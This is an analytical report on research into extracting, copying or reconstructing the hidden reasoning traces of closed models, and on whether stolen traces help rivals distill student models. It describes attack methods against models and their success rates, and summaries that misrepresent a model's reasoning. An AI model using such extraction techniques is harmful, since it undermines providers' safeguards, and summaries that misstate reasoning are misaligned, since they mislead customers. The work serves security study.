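Unlike the other methods, the redirection method of Luo and colleagues switched off the model's normal reasoning and gave the model a visible place to work instead. The model had no hidden trace to copy, so Luo and colleagues could only test whether the visible reasoning was of the same kind as ordinary reasoning.

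Visible reasoning raised accuracy about as much as ordinary hidden reasoning did. DeepSeek solved 30.5% of the problems without reasoning, 73.3% with visible reasoning and 70.0% with hidden reasoning. For GLM, the figures were 21.4%, 84.3% and 89.9%. An explanation that the model made up after finding the answer could not have raised accuracy like this.

Luo and colleagues also compared the structure of the traces. They had a language model sort each piece of reasoning into one of seven kinds, such as planning, exploring or verifying, and found broadly similar proportions in ordinary and redirected traces. They argue that it would be difficult for the traces to match in accuracy, wording and structure together without reproducing the underlying reasoning.

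The accuracy results support this better than the other two do. Most competent solutions to a competition problem involve some planning, calculation and checking, so similar proportions of these are not very surprising. GLM's redirected reasoning also shared less than half as many five-word phrases with ordinary traces as two ordinary traces shared with each other. For both models, redirected reasoning was about 1.4 times as long as ordinary reasoning. An attacker who uses this method gets real reasoning from the teacher, but in a somewhat different style.

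### How close a reconstruction gets

The reconstructions that Zhang and colleagues made of DeepSeek-R1's traces can be measured in the same way. With a summary to work from, they averaged 4,972 tokens, against 6,131 for R1's own traces. The length error is therefore

*| 4,972 / 6,131 − 1 | ≈ 19%*,

and F1, as mentioned earlier, was about 53. To see what this means, treat the averages as if they described a single pair of traces. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the number of shared tokens:

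*s = 0.53 × (4,972 + 6,131) / 2 ≈ 2,940*.

That is 59% of the reconstruction and 48% of the original. The ROUGE-L score of 25 implies that only about 1,400 tokens, or 23% of the original, appear in the same order. The reconstruction is not a copy. It would miss the 90% criterion on length alone, and by far more on wording.

The reconstructions may look even weaker next to the results of Luo and colleagues, who found a ROUGE-1 of 59 to 61 and a ROUGE-L of 20 between two independent traces from the same model. The reconstructions scored 57 and 25 against R1's traces. The models and questions differ, so neither gap means much. But a reconstruction can score in this range by solving the same problem in a similar style, without any knowledge of what was in the particular trace that R1 wrote.

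Even these results depended heavily on training. Without it, the reconstructing model wrote only about 1,000 tokens. When Qu and colleagues tested reconstruction on their three newer models, the scores were similar to that untrained model's, with F1 between 32 and 35 and ROUGE-L between 18 and 22. None of those reconstructions met even the 90% criterion.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on R1's own traces, to find the best result the method could hope for. Without a summary, this version averaged 6,021 tokens, a length error of under 2%. Its F1 was 57 and its ROUGE-L only 28. The training had taught it how long R1's traces usually are, but not what R1 had written in each case. (Averages can also hide large errors in individual traces, since some that are too long will cancel out others that are too short.)

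### What carries over to closed models

Tests on open models show that a reasoning model can reproduce more than 20,000 tokens of its own trace almost perfectly, but they don't show how often a closed model would do so. Closed frontier models have been trained against this, as Panfilov and colleagues point out, whereas the open models seem to have had little resistance. Most EchoCoT failures were outputs of the wrong length, and Qu and colleagues found no refusals among those that were too short. Luo and colleagues' redirection method worked on both of their open models but failed every time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

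Tests on open models help show which indirect evidence to trust. For closed models, the main evidence is how closely a recovered trace's length matches the reported token count, and some researchers have relied on this entirely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* accepted a recovered trace from Claude Sonnet 4.6 if its token count was within about 1% of the reported count, and one from GPT-5 mini if it was within 64 tokens.

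The EchoCoT results allow a rough check of this practice. Qu and colleagues classified every failure across their 660 test questions, including those where the model rewrote the content but kept about the right length. Their counts imply that, among recovered traces within 10% of the right length, about 97% for DeepSeek, 92% for GLM and 78% for Qwen also had an exact match of at least 90. So if an attack works by making a model copy its trace, a good length match is fairly strong evidence of a good copy, though stronger for some models than for others.

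The same inference would be badly wrong for a reconstruction, as the version trained on R1's traces shows. It also becomes less reliable when an attacker aims for the right length. One version of EchoCoT refined its wording using length alone. On DeepSeek, its average length error was 30%, compared with 52% for the version that also used a summary, but its exact match was lower, at 67 compared with 82.

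Comparing a recovered trace with the provider's summary also gives some indication of the trace's accuracy. In 1,024 cases from open models, Qu and colleagues measured the share of the summary's tokens that appeared in the recovered trace. This share had a rank correlation of 0.53 with F1, their measure of how well the recovered trace matched the original, and the relationship was generally stronger when the lengths also matched. The share is a useful signal but far from a reliable test of any single trace. The summaries were also made for the experiment, at roughly a fifth to a quarter of the trace's length, and a real provider's summary may leave out more or describe the reasoning less accurately.

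The attack that Panfilov and colleagues used has no equivalent check. Qu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because open models don't have encrypted blocks. Part of the attack could still be tested by giving a small open model a known trace and measuring how accurately it copies the text. That would give an error rate for copying, but not for the models that Panfilov and colleagues used to copy traces.

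## Tests on closed models, where the original cannot be seen

Researchers who recover a trace from Claude, GPT or Gemini cannot see the original, so they cannot calculate any of the overlap scores from the open-model tests. The provider does release the final answer, the number of tokens in the hidden trace and usually a summary of it. Researchers have therefore used three substitute checks, though a bad copy can pass any one of them. They compare the copy's length with the billed token count, look for the summary's content in the copy, or test whether a model solves as many problems when it reasons in visible text as when its reasoning is hidden.

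### Length and the billed token count

Panfilov and colleagues compared the lengths of hidden traces and their transcripts on 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. They transcribed each trace with a weaker model, then sent the transcript back to the original model as ordinary input and noted how many tokens the provider counted. They compared this with the provider's count for the hidden trace, which they treated as exact because the provider bills customers by it. Both counts came from the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The two counts were close for most problems on every model they tested.

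*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports match rates for a variant of the same attack on a training set of about 8,000 mathematics questions.

| Model | Tolerance | Traces within tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 64 tokens | 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, limited thinking budget | 1% or 3 tokens, whichever is larger | 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort | 1% or 3 tokens, whichever is larger | 99.4% |

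The paper describes all of these as matches within 1%, which slightly overstates their precision. With the limited budget, the median Sonnet trace had 175 tokens, so the three-token allowance is 1.7%. OpenAI rounds GPT-5 mini's counts to multiples of 64, so no finer comparison is possible. A gap of 64 tokens is 1% of a 6,400-token trace but 16% of a 400-token one. The Sonnet traces were also short, with a median of 430 tokens even at maximum effort. On open models, traces over 16,000 tokens were much harder to copy than shorter ones, so these match rates may not hold for the long traces that a rival would most want.

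Qu and colleagues' attack makes a model copy its own reasoning trace during a tool call. They tried it on two Claude models and three of Google's cheaper Gemini models, using 400 questions in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Typical recovered length | Typical reported length | Within 10% | Within 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,849 | 3,744 | 36.5% | 58.5% |
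| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 774 | 991 | 32.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 723 | 1,474 | 19.3% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,403 | 1,747 | 9.5% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,017 | 1,280 | 17.0% | 82.8% |

The paper's most striking result is a single very long trace from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers obtained by raising the model's reasoning level and output limit. The recovered text had 33,463 tokens and Google reported 32,948, so the length error is

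*| 33,463 / 32,948 − 1 | ≈ 1.6%*.

This doesn't mean that 98.4% of the text is right. Qu and colleagues counted the recovered text with a public tokenizer, and they note that two tokenizers can count the same text differently. If the public one produced 5% more tokens than Google's for this text, a perfect copy would show a 5% error, and a copy with a 1.6% error could be missing about 3% of the original.

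Different tokenizers may also explain why few Claude traces came within 10% of the reported length but around 80% came within 30%. For both models, the typical recovered trace was about 20% shorter than reported. Complete copies would look short like this if Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces than the public one. A tokenizer difference probably doesn't explain the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose typical recovered trace was half the reported length.

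Another problem is that Qu and colleagues used length to produce these results as well as to judge them. Their method makes up to three attempts at each trace and keeps the one closest to the reported length. Imagine an attack that only guesses, and whose guesses each have a 10% chance of coming within 10% of the right length. If the guesses are independent, the best of three will do so with probability

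*1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%*.

That is higher than the actual figure for three of the five models, so the length matches are weak evidence of copying in this attack on closed models.

### Could a model invent text of the right length?

The same suspicion is much less plausible for the transcription attacks. Suppose the weaker model could not read the encrypted block and made up some reasoning, and the lengths of its made-up traces were normally distributed around the true length with a standard deviation of 20%. Only about 4% of them would fall within 1% of the true length. Repeated sampling wouldn't help much, since getting 99.9% of traces that close would take about 170 tries for each trace. The weaker model must have had access to something that determined the length, and the trace itself is the obvious candidate.

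But a model with access to a trace can still copy it inaccurately. It could change a number, reword a sentence or correct the grammar without changing the length much. EchoCoT sometimes produced copies like this on open models.

Average lengths are even weaker evidence, as results from Luo and colleagues inadvertently show. On 80 competition mathematics problems, the hidden reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 27,846 tokens. With hidden reasoning switched off, so that there was no hidden trace to copy, its redirected output averaged 27,851 tokens.

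An invented trace would probably be tidy and padded. In the greatest common divisor example, a model working from the visible text might reach the right length by restating the question and checking that 21 divides both numbers, but it would still miss the factoring. The best evidence that a trace was not invented is therefore material that the model could not have derived from the visible text.

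Several of the transcripts contain such material. In their demonstration on Claude, Panfilov and colleagues sent the weaker model only the encrypted block and a request to copy it out, so any details of the original problem in the transcript must have come from the block. Green's replay experiment is a cleaner check because he already knew the social security number that reappeared, but its scale was tiny. Some of the private details that Panfilov and colleagues found in public session logs also appear nowhere in the visible conversation, so they can't be checked against the log.

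The chemistry test on GPT-5, in which the model's only visible reply was that it was ready, has a similar weakness. The transcript names a topic, but the weaker model could have made it up, since nothing visible confirms that GPT-5 chose it. However, the transcript also had the same number of tokens as GPT-5's hidden reasoning, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the weaker model had made up the topic.

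The wording of the transcript is evidence too. It begins "We need need comply, internal reasoning maybe pick topic and work through", unlike the prose GPT-5 writes for customers. Panfilov and colleagues found such garbled passages more often in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini, and noted that a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, had described similar ones. The traces that Qu and colleagues recovered from Gemini 3.5 Flash are strange in a different way. In one, the model simulates a Google search for the question, then switches to Chinese while trying to recall a university textbook.

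Rough wording is good evidence that a text is not a neat explanation written after the fact, but it does little to show that the text copies one particular trace. A model that solves the problem again in visible text will also produce hesitations and reversals, and even Zhang and colleagues' reconstructions contained hesitations. GPT-5.6 Luna, which transcribed GPT-5's reasoning, is also an OpenAI model and may reason in the same clipped style.

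A better test would be to transcribe the same block several times, preferably with different weak models, and compare the results. Separate attempts at a problem share little phrasing, so two transcripts that matched almost word for word over thousands of tokens would almost certainly have a common source. The test would miss only errors that both models made in the same place.

Qu and colleagues describe a similar case with a different hidden text, the instructions that OpenAI gives o4-mini when customers use it through the API. The model returned what appeared to be these instructions, and they matched an already public version, down to an unusual numerical score for how long an answer should be. Green had found that models readily make up such instructions, but made-up ones would be very unlikely to match on that detail.

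### Agreement with the summary

A recovered trace should contain whatever the provider's summary mentions, but this is a weak test on easy problems, where the summary can contain the whole solution and a trace invented from it would also pass. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone who eats three apples, two oranges and two bananas, one piece a day, and asks how many orders are possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6's summary gives the whole solution in a few lines, including the answer, 210. GPT-5 mini's summary goes through the calculation twice.

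Qu and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. They had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, split each summary into separate claims and judge whether the recovered trace supported them. They also used the share of the summary's tokens found in the trace, which they had tested on open models. To turn this share into an estimate of F1, they fitted a straight line to the open-model results. With both scores on a scale of 0 to 100, the line is

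*estimated F1 = 0.88 × (summary tokens found) + 15*.

The last column of the table applies this formula to each model's average. The results cover only traces that had a summary and came within 30% of the reported length.

| Model | Summary claims supported | Summary tokens found | Estimated F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 61% | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93% | 44% | 53 |
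| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 48% | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 83% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 84% | 89 |

The high scores for claims show that the recovered text is about the right problem and reaches the same conclusions, but any competent solution would score almost as high. The F1 estimates are more informative. In Luo and colleagues' tests, two independent traces from the same open model scored about 60 on a very similar measure. The Claude estimates are far above 60, which suggests copying, and the Gemini estimates are mostly around or below it.

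These estimates are rough. The correlation behind the formula is 0.58, so the summary explains only about a third of the variation in F1. Summary style also differs by provider. One Gemini summary is a first-person essay about how the model approached the problem, full of phrases a real trace would be unlikely to contain, so even a perfect copy of the trace might score poorly against it.

Claude's summaries sometimes allow a stricter test because they can keep some of the trace's wording. In an example from Sonnet 4.6, the first dozen or so lines of the summary and the recovered trace are nearly identical. Another model usually writes the summary, and the model under attack presumably has no access to it. If so, the lines probably match because both texts reproduce the same original. The recovered trace also contains a complete Python program, while the summary only mentions that the model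 is ready to write one. This is weaker evidence because the model could have produced the program by working out the answer again.

### When the summary is wrong

Checks against a summary are reliable only if the summary describes the trace accurately. Panfilov and colleagues found many that did not, although they give no overall rate. In the competition geometry problem mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.8's transcript gives the answer at the start and then becomes quite muddled. The model begins the geometry, tries to remember the published answer, considers a different number and attributes the problem to a 2019 competition, although it comes from 2025. None of this appears in the summary excerpt printed in the paper.

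The summary makes a remembered answer look to a customer like one the model worked out. Panfilov and colleagues are also concerned that summaries can turn barely legible reasoning, like GPT-5's in the chemistry test, into clear prose, so that a reader could not tell how confused the original was.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the transcript that is the evidence against the summary, so if the two disagree, the error could be in either. In the geometry example the transcript seems more credible, because a weak model that was improving or padding the text would be unlikely to add a wrong date and a failed attempt to remember the answer. If the transcript merely lacked a step that the summary included, it would be harder to tell which was wrong. Outsiders therefore can't reliably estimate from transcripts alone how often summaries are misleading. A provider could measure this easily, since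 it has both the original reasoning and the summaries.

Misleading summaries also make the results of Qu and colleagues harder to interpret. A faithful copy will score badly against an inaccurate summary, so the low Gemini scores do not prove that the copies were bad. A trace that fully agrees with its summary may also just repeat a cleaned-up version of the reasoning.

### Accuracy when the reasoning is visible

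Luo and colleagues could not check length or summaries in the same way, because their redirection method has the model reason in visible text from the start. Instead, they measured how many problems the model solved. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 80 mathematics problems, on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions, here excluding mathematics), and on 100 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

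| Test | Reasoning | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | None | 72.5 | 42.5 | 25.0 | – |
| Mathematics | Hidden | 86.3 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Mathematics | Redirected | 85.0 | 81.3 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None | 24.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hidden | 33.0 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
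| Humanity's Last Exam | Redirected | 27.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
| Programming | None | 58.0 | 52.0 | 47.0 | – |
| Programming | Hidden | 83.0 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Programming | Redirected | 82.0 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 |

Astra has no score without reasoning because OpenAI does not let customers switch its reasoning off. For the other models, one can calculate how much of the benefit of hidden reasoning the redirected reasoning recovered. For Sol on mathematics, this is

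*(91.3 − 25.0) / (97.5 − 25.0) ≈ 91%*.

On programming, the corresponding figure is at least 96% for all three models. The results on Humanity's Last Exam are less clear. Opus recovered only a third of the benefit there, but hidden reasoning added just nine points, and with 100 questions a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

The redirected text evidently helps the model find the answer. Asking Sol to show its steps in an ordinary reply raised its mathematics score from 25.0% to only 36.3%. With redirected reasoning, it scored 91.3% and used an average of 3,481 reasoning tokens. With its own hidden reasoning at medium effort, it scored 92.5% and used an average of 3,403. Sol therefore seems to do about as much useful reasoning in the redirected text as in its hidden reasoning.

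None of this shows that the redirected text is the same as the hidden text. The scores measure only whether the answers were right, and different arguments can lead to the same right answer. The lengths also rule out close copies in some cases. On mathematics, Opus averaged 24,087 tokens of hidden reasoning but 16,283 tokens of redirected output, with almost the same accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra averaged 2,313 tokens of hidden reasoning and 652 of redirected output. Luo and colleagues accept that the text may be a by-product of the unusual request rather than the reasoning the model would otherwise have written.

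A high score also does not show that the reasoning took place in the visible text, as Luo and colleagues point out. They set Astra's hidden reasoning to the lowest level available and tried several versions of their request. With the version they chose for the main comparison, OpenAI reported no hidden reasoning on about 94% of the mathematics problems. Another version was more accurate, at 97.5%, but Astra wrote only 594 visible tokens per problem on average and used 1,386 hidden ones. Choosing between the two by accuracy would have favored the version that left most of the reasoning hidden.

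## Training experiments on what a recovered trace adds to a copied model

A rival without the hidden traces still has plenty of text to train a student model on. It can use the visible answers and summaries, reconstruct the reasoning from them, or download traces that open-weight models have written. If *S* is the student's test score after training on one of these, the true traces add

*value = S(true traces) − max[ S(visible text), S(reconstructions), S(open traces) ]*.

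None of the experiments below measured all four scores for a closed model, so any answer has to combine studies that each cover part of the question.

### Reconstructions against free traces

Zhang and colleagues sent GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 questions from OpenThoughts, a public set of about 114,000 reasoning problems with DeepSeek-R1's traces. They reconstructed reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, then trained two student models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the result. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) For comparison, they trained other copies on GPT-5.4 mini's visible text and on R1's traces. The table shows the percentage of questions each student got right on MATH500, JEEBench and LiveCodeBench (LCB).

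| Training text | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Qwen, LCB | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Llama, LCB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Reconstructions | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 | 52.4 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |

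Training on the reconstructions gave much better results than training on the visible text, but this comparison exaggerates their benefit because training on the visible text made both students worse. Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 before any of this training, 13.0% after training on the answers, and 52.4% after training on the reconstructions, so about three-quarters of the difference between the last two scores is only a return to its original level. The near-zero programming scores suggest that the students had stopped giving answers in the form the test expects, since they are unlikely to have forgotten how to program.

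R1's traces, which anyone can download, are a much harder standard for the reconstructions to match. Qwen did better with the reconstructions than with R1's traces on MATH500, equally well on JEEBench and worse on LiveCodeBench. Llama did clearly better with R1's traces on two of the tests and about the same on the third. Averaged over both models and all three tests, R1's traces led by 1.9 points.

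R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, which makes this result less surprising. The two models score 91.6% and 91.4% on MATH500, and R1 is slightly ahead on the other two tests. The experiment shows that a rival can turn a closed model's visible output into useful training text, but a rival who already had R1's traces would have had little reason to do so. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on both R1's traces and the reconstructions, with bare answers for programming questions, it reached 57.6% on MATH500, below its score with R1's traces alone.

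A closed model is a more attractive target when it is far ahead of any open model. Zhang and colleagues simulated that gap by assuming that the rival had only a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The small model scores 32.6% on JEEBench, against 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen scored 19.7% on JEEBench after training on the small model's traces. It scored 31.6% after training on reconstructions that the reconstructing model, itself trained on the small model's traces, produced from GPT-5.4 mini's output. The reconstructions also gave higher scores in four of the other five comparisons. The advantage of access to the closed model thus depends heavily on which open models the rival could use instead.

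### Reconstructions against true traces

This comparison lacks GPT-5.4 mini's true traces, but Zhang and colleagues ran the same experiment with R1 as the target, whose traces are public. The reconstructing model again learned only from the small distilled model. The table gives the average over both students and all three tests.

| Training text | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No extra training | 33.4 |
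| R1's answers | 29.8 |
| R1's answers and summaries | 31.4 |
| Reconstructions from answers | 32.1 |
| Reconstructions from answers and summaries | 37.0 |
| R1's true traces | 40.4 |

The true traces raised the average score by 7.0 points, and the better reconstructions raised it by 3.7, about half as much. The gap varied a lot by model and benchmark. Qwen scored almost the same with both on MATH500, but the true traces were ahead by 7.4 points for Qwen on JEEBench and by 9.4 for Llama on MATH500.

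The reconstructing model relied heavily on the summaries. Without them, students trained on its reconstructions did slightly worse on average than students given no further training. Zhang and colleagues call this setting effective because training on the reconstructions beat training on bare answers, but a rival also has the option of not training the student at all.

With a reconstructing model trained on R1's own traces, the average rose to 39.8 with summaries and was 38.7 without them. A rival who already has those traces doesn't need to reconstruct them, however. The reconstructions made with summaries beat the real traces in three of the six comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reconstructions are cleaner because the reconstructing model knows the answer in advance, while real traces include dead ends. This may be right, but two of the three wins were by around two points,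 and chance can easily move a score on 500 questions by that much.

Increasing the number of questions with reconstructions from GPT-5.4 mini from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%. That is well above the 72.2% Qwen reached with 10,000 of R1's traces, but nobody trained it on 15,000 R1 traces for comparison, and the public collection has many more.

### Why a rival would not stop at imitation

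These students learned only by imitating text, but a company building a serious competitor would probably continue with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tests how this further training affects the value of a trace.

The researchers first compared imitation, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two. All but the smallest student learned from a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had been trained with reinforcement learning; the smallest had a smaller teacher. Each student used the same questions for both kinds of training. Scores are averages over three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder Minerva and MATH500.

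| Student | Untrained | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best for every student model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it added more than six points for Gemma and Llama but at most 1.3 for the Qwen models. Earlier studies disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better, and these results don't settle the question for large models, because the researchers lacked the computing power to run reinforcement learning on models above three billion parameters.

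They did compare the two methods separately on some larger models, mostly by testing versions that others had already trained. Reinforcement learning usually did better there too. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often wrote Python code and then made up the output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit because it often led to correct answers. Imitation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no code.

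The two methods work well together because they reward different things. In distillation, the student's penalty for each text *x* that the teacher wrote is

*loss = −log p(x)*,

where *p(x)* is the probability that the student would have written the same text. Suppose the teacher sometimes solves a problem by factoring and sometimes by Euclid's algorithm. If the student gives one of these approaches a probability of 50%, the penalty is about 0.7, but at 0.1% it is about 6.9. The cheapest policy is to give every approach the teacher uses a reasonable probability, even if the student often bungles some of them. Reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, so it tends to concentrate on whichever approaches already work.

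The difference appears when a model gets several attempts at each question and the question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each question to estimate the solve rate for up to 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning gave better results on the first attempt, but distillation did more to increase the number of questions the student could solve given many attempts.

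Reinforcement learning needs such occasional successes. If a student model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success to reward. If imitation raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to about 34%. The student would still be wrong 95% of the time, so a test at this stage would make the stolen reasoning look nearly useless, even though it had given reinforcement learning many more successes to reward.

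This also explains why a recovered trace may not need to be accurate. It only has to enable the student to produce correct answers, and a reconstruction could do that as well as a perfect copy.

### Expanded summaries against full traces

To test this, the same researchers used a simpler form of reconstruction than Zhang and colleagues did. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with no special training for the task, each question and a summary of a solution, and had it write the solution out in full. They then trained the student, Llama-3.2-3B, first to imitate these expanded summaries and then with reinforcement learning.

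In the first round, the researchers had the Qwen teacher's full traces for comparison. They also transcribed the hidden traces of GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and trained student models on the transcripts. The table shows scores after reinforcement learning. The second round repeated both stages with harder questions.

| Text imitated before RL | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
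| None | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen, expanded summaries | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen, full traces | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen, expanded summaries, second round | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen, full traces, second round | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, full traces | 47.2 | 21.9 | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full traces | 45.8 | 22.8 | 18.6 |

On the two harder tests, expanded summaries were as good as full traces after one round of reinforcement learning. Full traces had been ahead by two to three and a half points before that round, so a comparison at that stage would have overstated their value. The researchers focus on the harder tests because a rival would want help with problems its model can't already solve.

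On GSM8K, however, the student trained on expanded summaries scored 12 points below the one trained on full traces, and even below the student that had imitated nothing. Averaged across all three tests, expanded summaries produced about 40% of the gain from full traces. A second round removed the GSM8K gap but opened one of about two points on each of the harder tests. The researchers think this may reflect differences that a single round was too short to show.

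Two further tests indicate that a rival would need both the information in the summaries and a full-length text for the student to copy to get these gains. When the small model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, imitating those solutions added nothing after reinforcement learning, so the useful information came from the teacher. Imitating the summaries themselves improved the student's scores before reinforcement learning but added nothing after it.

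For GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers report that expanded summaries again gave results similar to those from full traces after reinforcement learning. They also tried the method on Gemini Flash 3.6, but Google had already blocked the transcription attack, so they had no full traces to compare the summaries with.

However, the experiment may understate the value of full traces to a large company. The student gained slightly less from Claude's transcribed traces than from the full traces of Qwen2.5-14B, a much weaker model. This suggests that the student was too limited, or the questions too easy, to benefit from a better teacher. Claude's median trace in the main test had only 175 tokens, hardly longer than a normal answer. Judging from a printed example, the Qwen teacher's full trace was a tidy worked solution with no false starts. A competent model could restore most of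 what a summary of such a text leaves out.

The length limit could also matter, since all the mathematics tests cut a student off after 2,048 tokens. In a side experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on traces from Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, and its average score fell from 70.0% to 54.4%. With the usual, older teacher, it had risen to 80.1%. The researchers connect this kind of result with earlier findings that a student may struggle to learn from a much stronger teacher. The student may instead have learned to write long traces and reached the token limit before finishing. Either way, a test with such a low limit can't show what a student gains from traces of 20,000 tokens.

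The comparison between expanded summaries and full traces also rests on one student model. Qwen2.5 students ended up with the same scores whether they had imitated full traces, expanded summaries or nothing. Two small models, Gemma-2B and Falcon3-3B, were too weak for the method to work. A text's formatting could also matter as much as its content. When the student's prompt included a marker that opens a reasoning section, the average score after reinforcement learning rose from 26.8% to 28.8% for GPT-5 mini's traces, and from 26.3% to 29.1% for Claude's.

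The case for extending the results to frontier training therefore rests mostly on how companies train models. DeepSeek, for example, alternated imitation and reinforcement learning over three cycles when it developed R1, and a rival could substitute stolen text at the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning would therefore probably follow any theft, but this does not show that it would close the gap between expanded summaries and full traces for a model hundreds of times larger, working on problems that take hours. Summaries leak information at any scale, but Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's were typically about a quarter as long as its traces, and the omitted material could matter more on harder problems.

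### Poisoned traces

A provider might let outsiders see its model's reasoning but make that reasoning poor training data. *Antidistillation sampling*, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a stand-in student model to estimate which tokens would harm a model trained on them, then makes the provider's model more likely to choose those tokens. A stronger preference for these tokens does more damage to the student but also makes the provider's model give worse answers.

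*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested the method on two student models. The table gives average scores on the three mathematics tests, and the second column shows how much accuracy the teacher lost.

| Poisoning | Teacher's loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B, distilled | Qwen2.5-0.5B, then RL | Llama-3.2-3B, distilled | Llama-3.2-3B, then RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
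| RL only, no distillation | – | – | 40.3 | – | 24.3 |
| None | 0% | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low | 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild | 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High | 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

The Qwen results are the basis for the claim in the paper's title. Mild poisoning lowered the student's score by more than seven points after distillation, and reinforcement learning erased the whole deficit. But on average, the student that learned from clean traces finished only 0.3 points above the student that had never seen a trace, so there was almost no benefit for poisoning to remove. The benefit was somewhat larger on Minerva, about 2.5 points, and the students with low and mild poisoning kept nearly all of it.

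Training on clean traces raised Llama's score by 3.6 points, and the defence held up for this model. Students trained on poisoned traces scored lower than the one trained on no traces, so stealing the traces would have been a mistake. The researchers suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher. That is a reason to doubt that the method is clever, but a rival who trained on the poisoned traces would still end up with a worse model.

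The better objection is that poisoning makes the teacher less accurate. For Llama, weaker poisoning that lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than 10% had no noticeable effect on the student, and few providers would accept a loss of that size for every customer. Poisoned reasoning also does nothing against a rival who ignores it and reconstructs a trace from the answer, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

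### OpenAI's study of hacking skills

School mathematics is a poor guide to the abilities that worry governments. In November 2026 OpenAI described an internal study of how hacking skills pass from one model to another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains the concern that a student model could acquire skills that also help with attacks by learning from a teacher model's harmless work, such as programming or finding bugs to fix them.

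The study compared training on everything a customer would normally see, including the teacher model's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use, with training on text that included the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained student, so any consistent difference in results should come from the text.

According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the students trained on exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, in which they learn by imitation. After further training, they did better only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the students trained on visible text did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning.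 It also reports that exact traces gave an advantage at higher inference budgets, meaning more computation while the student works on a task, but omits the reversal at lower budgets.

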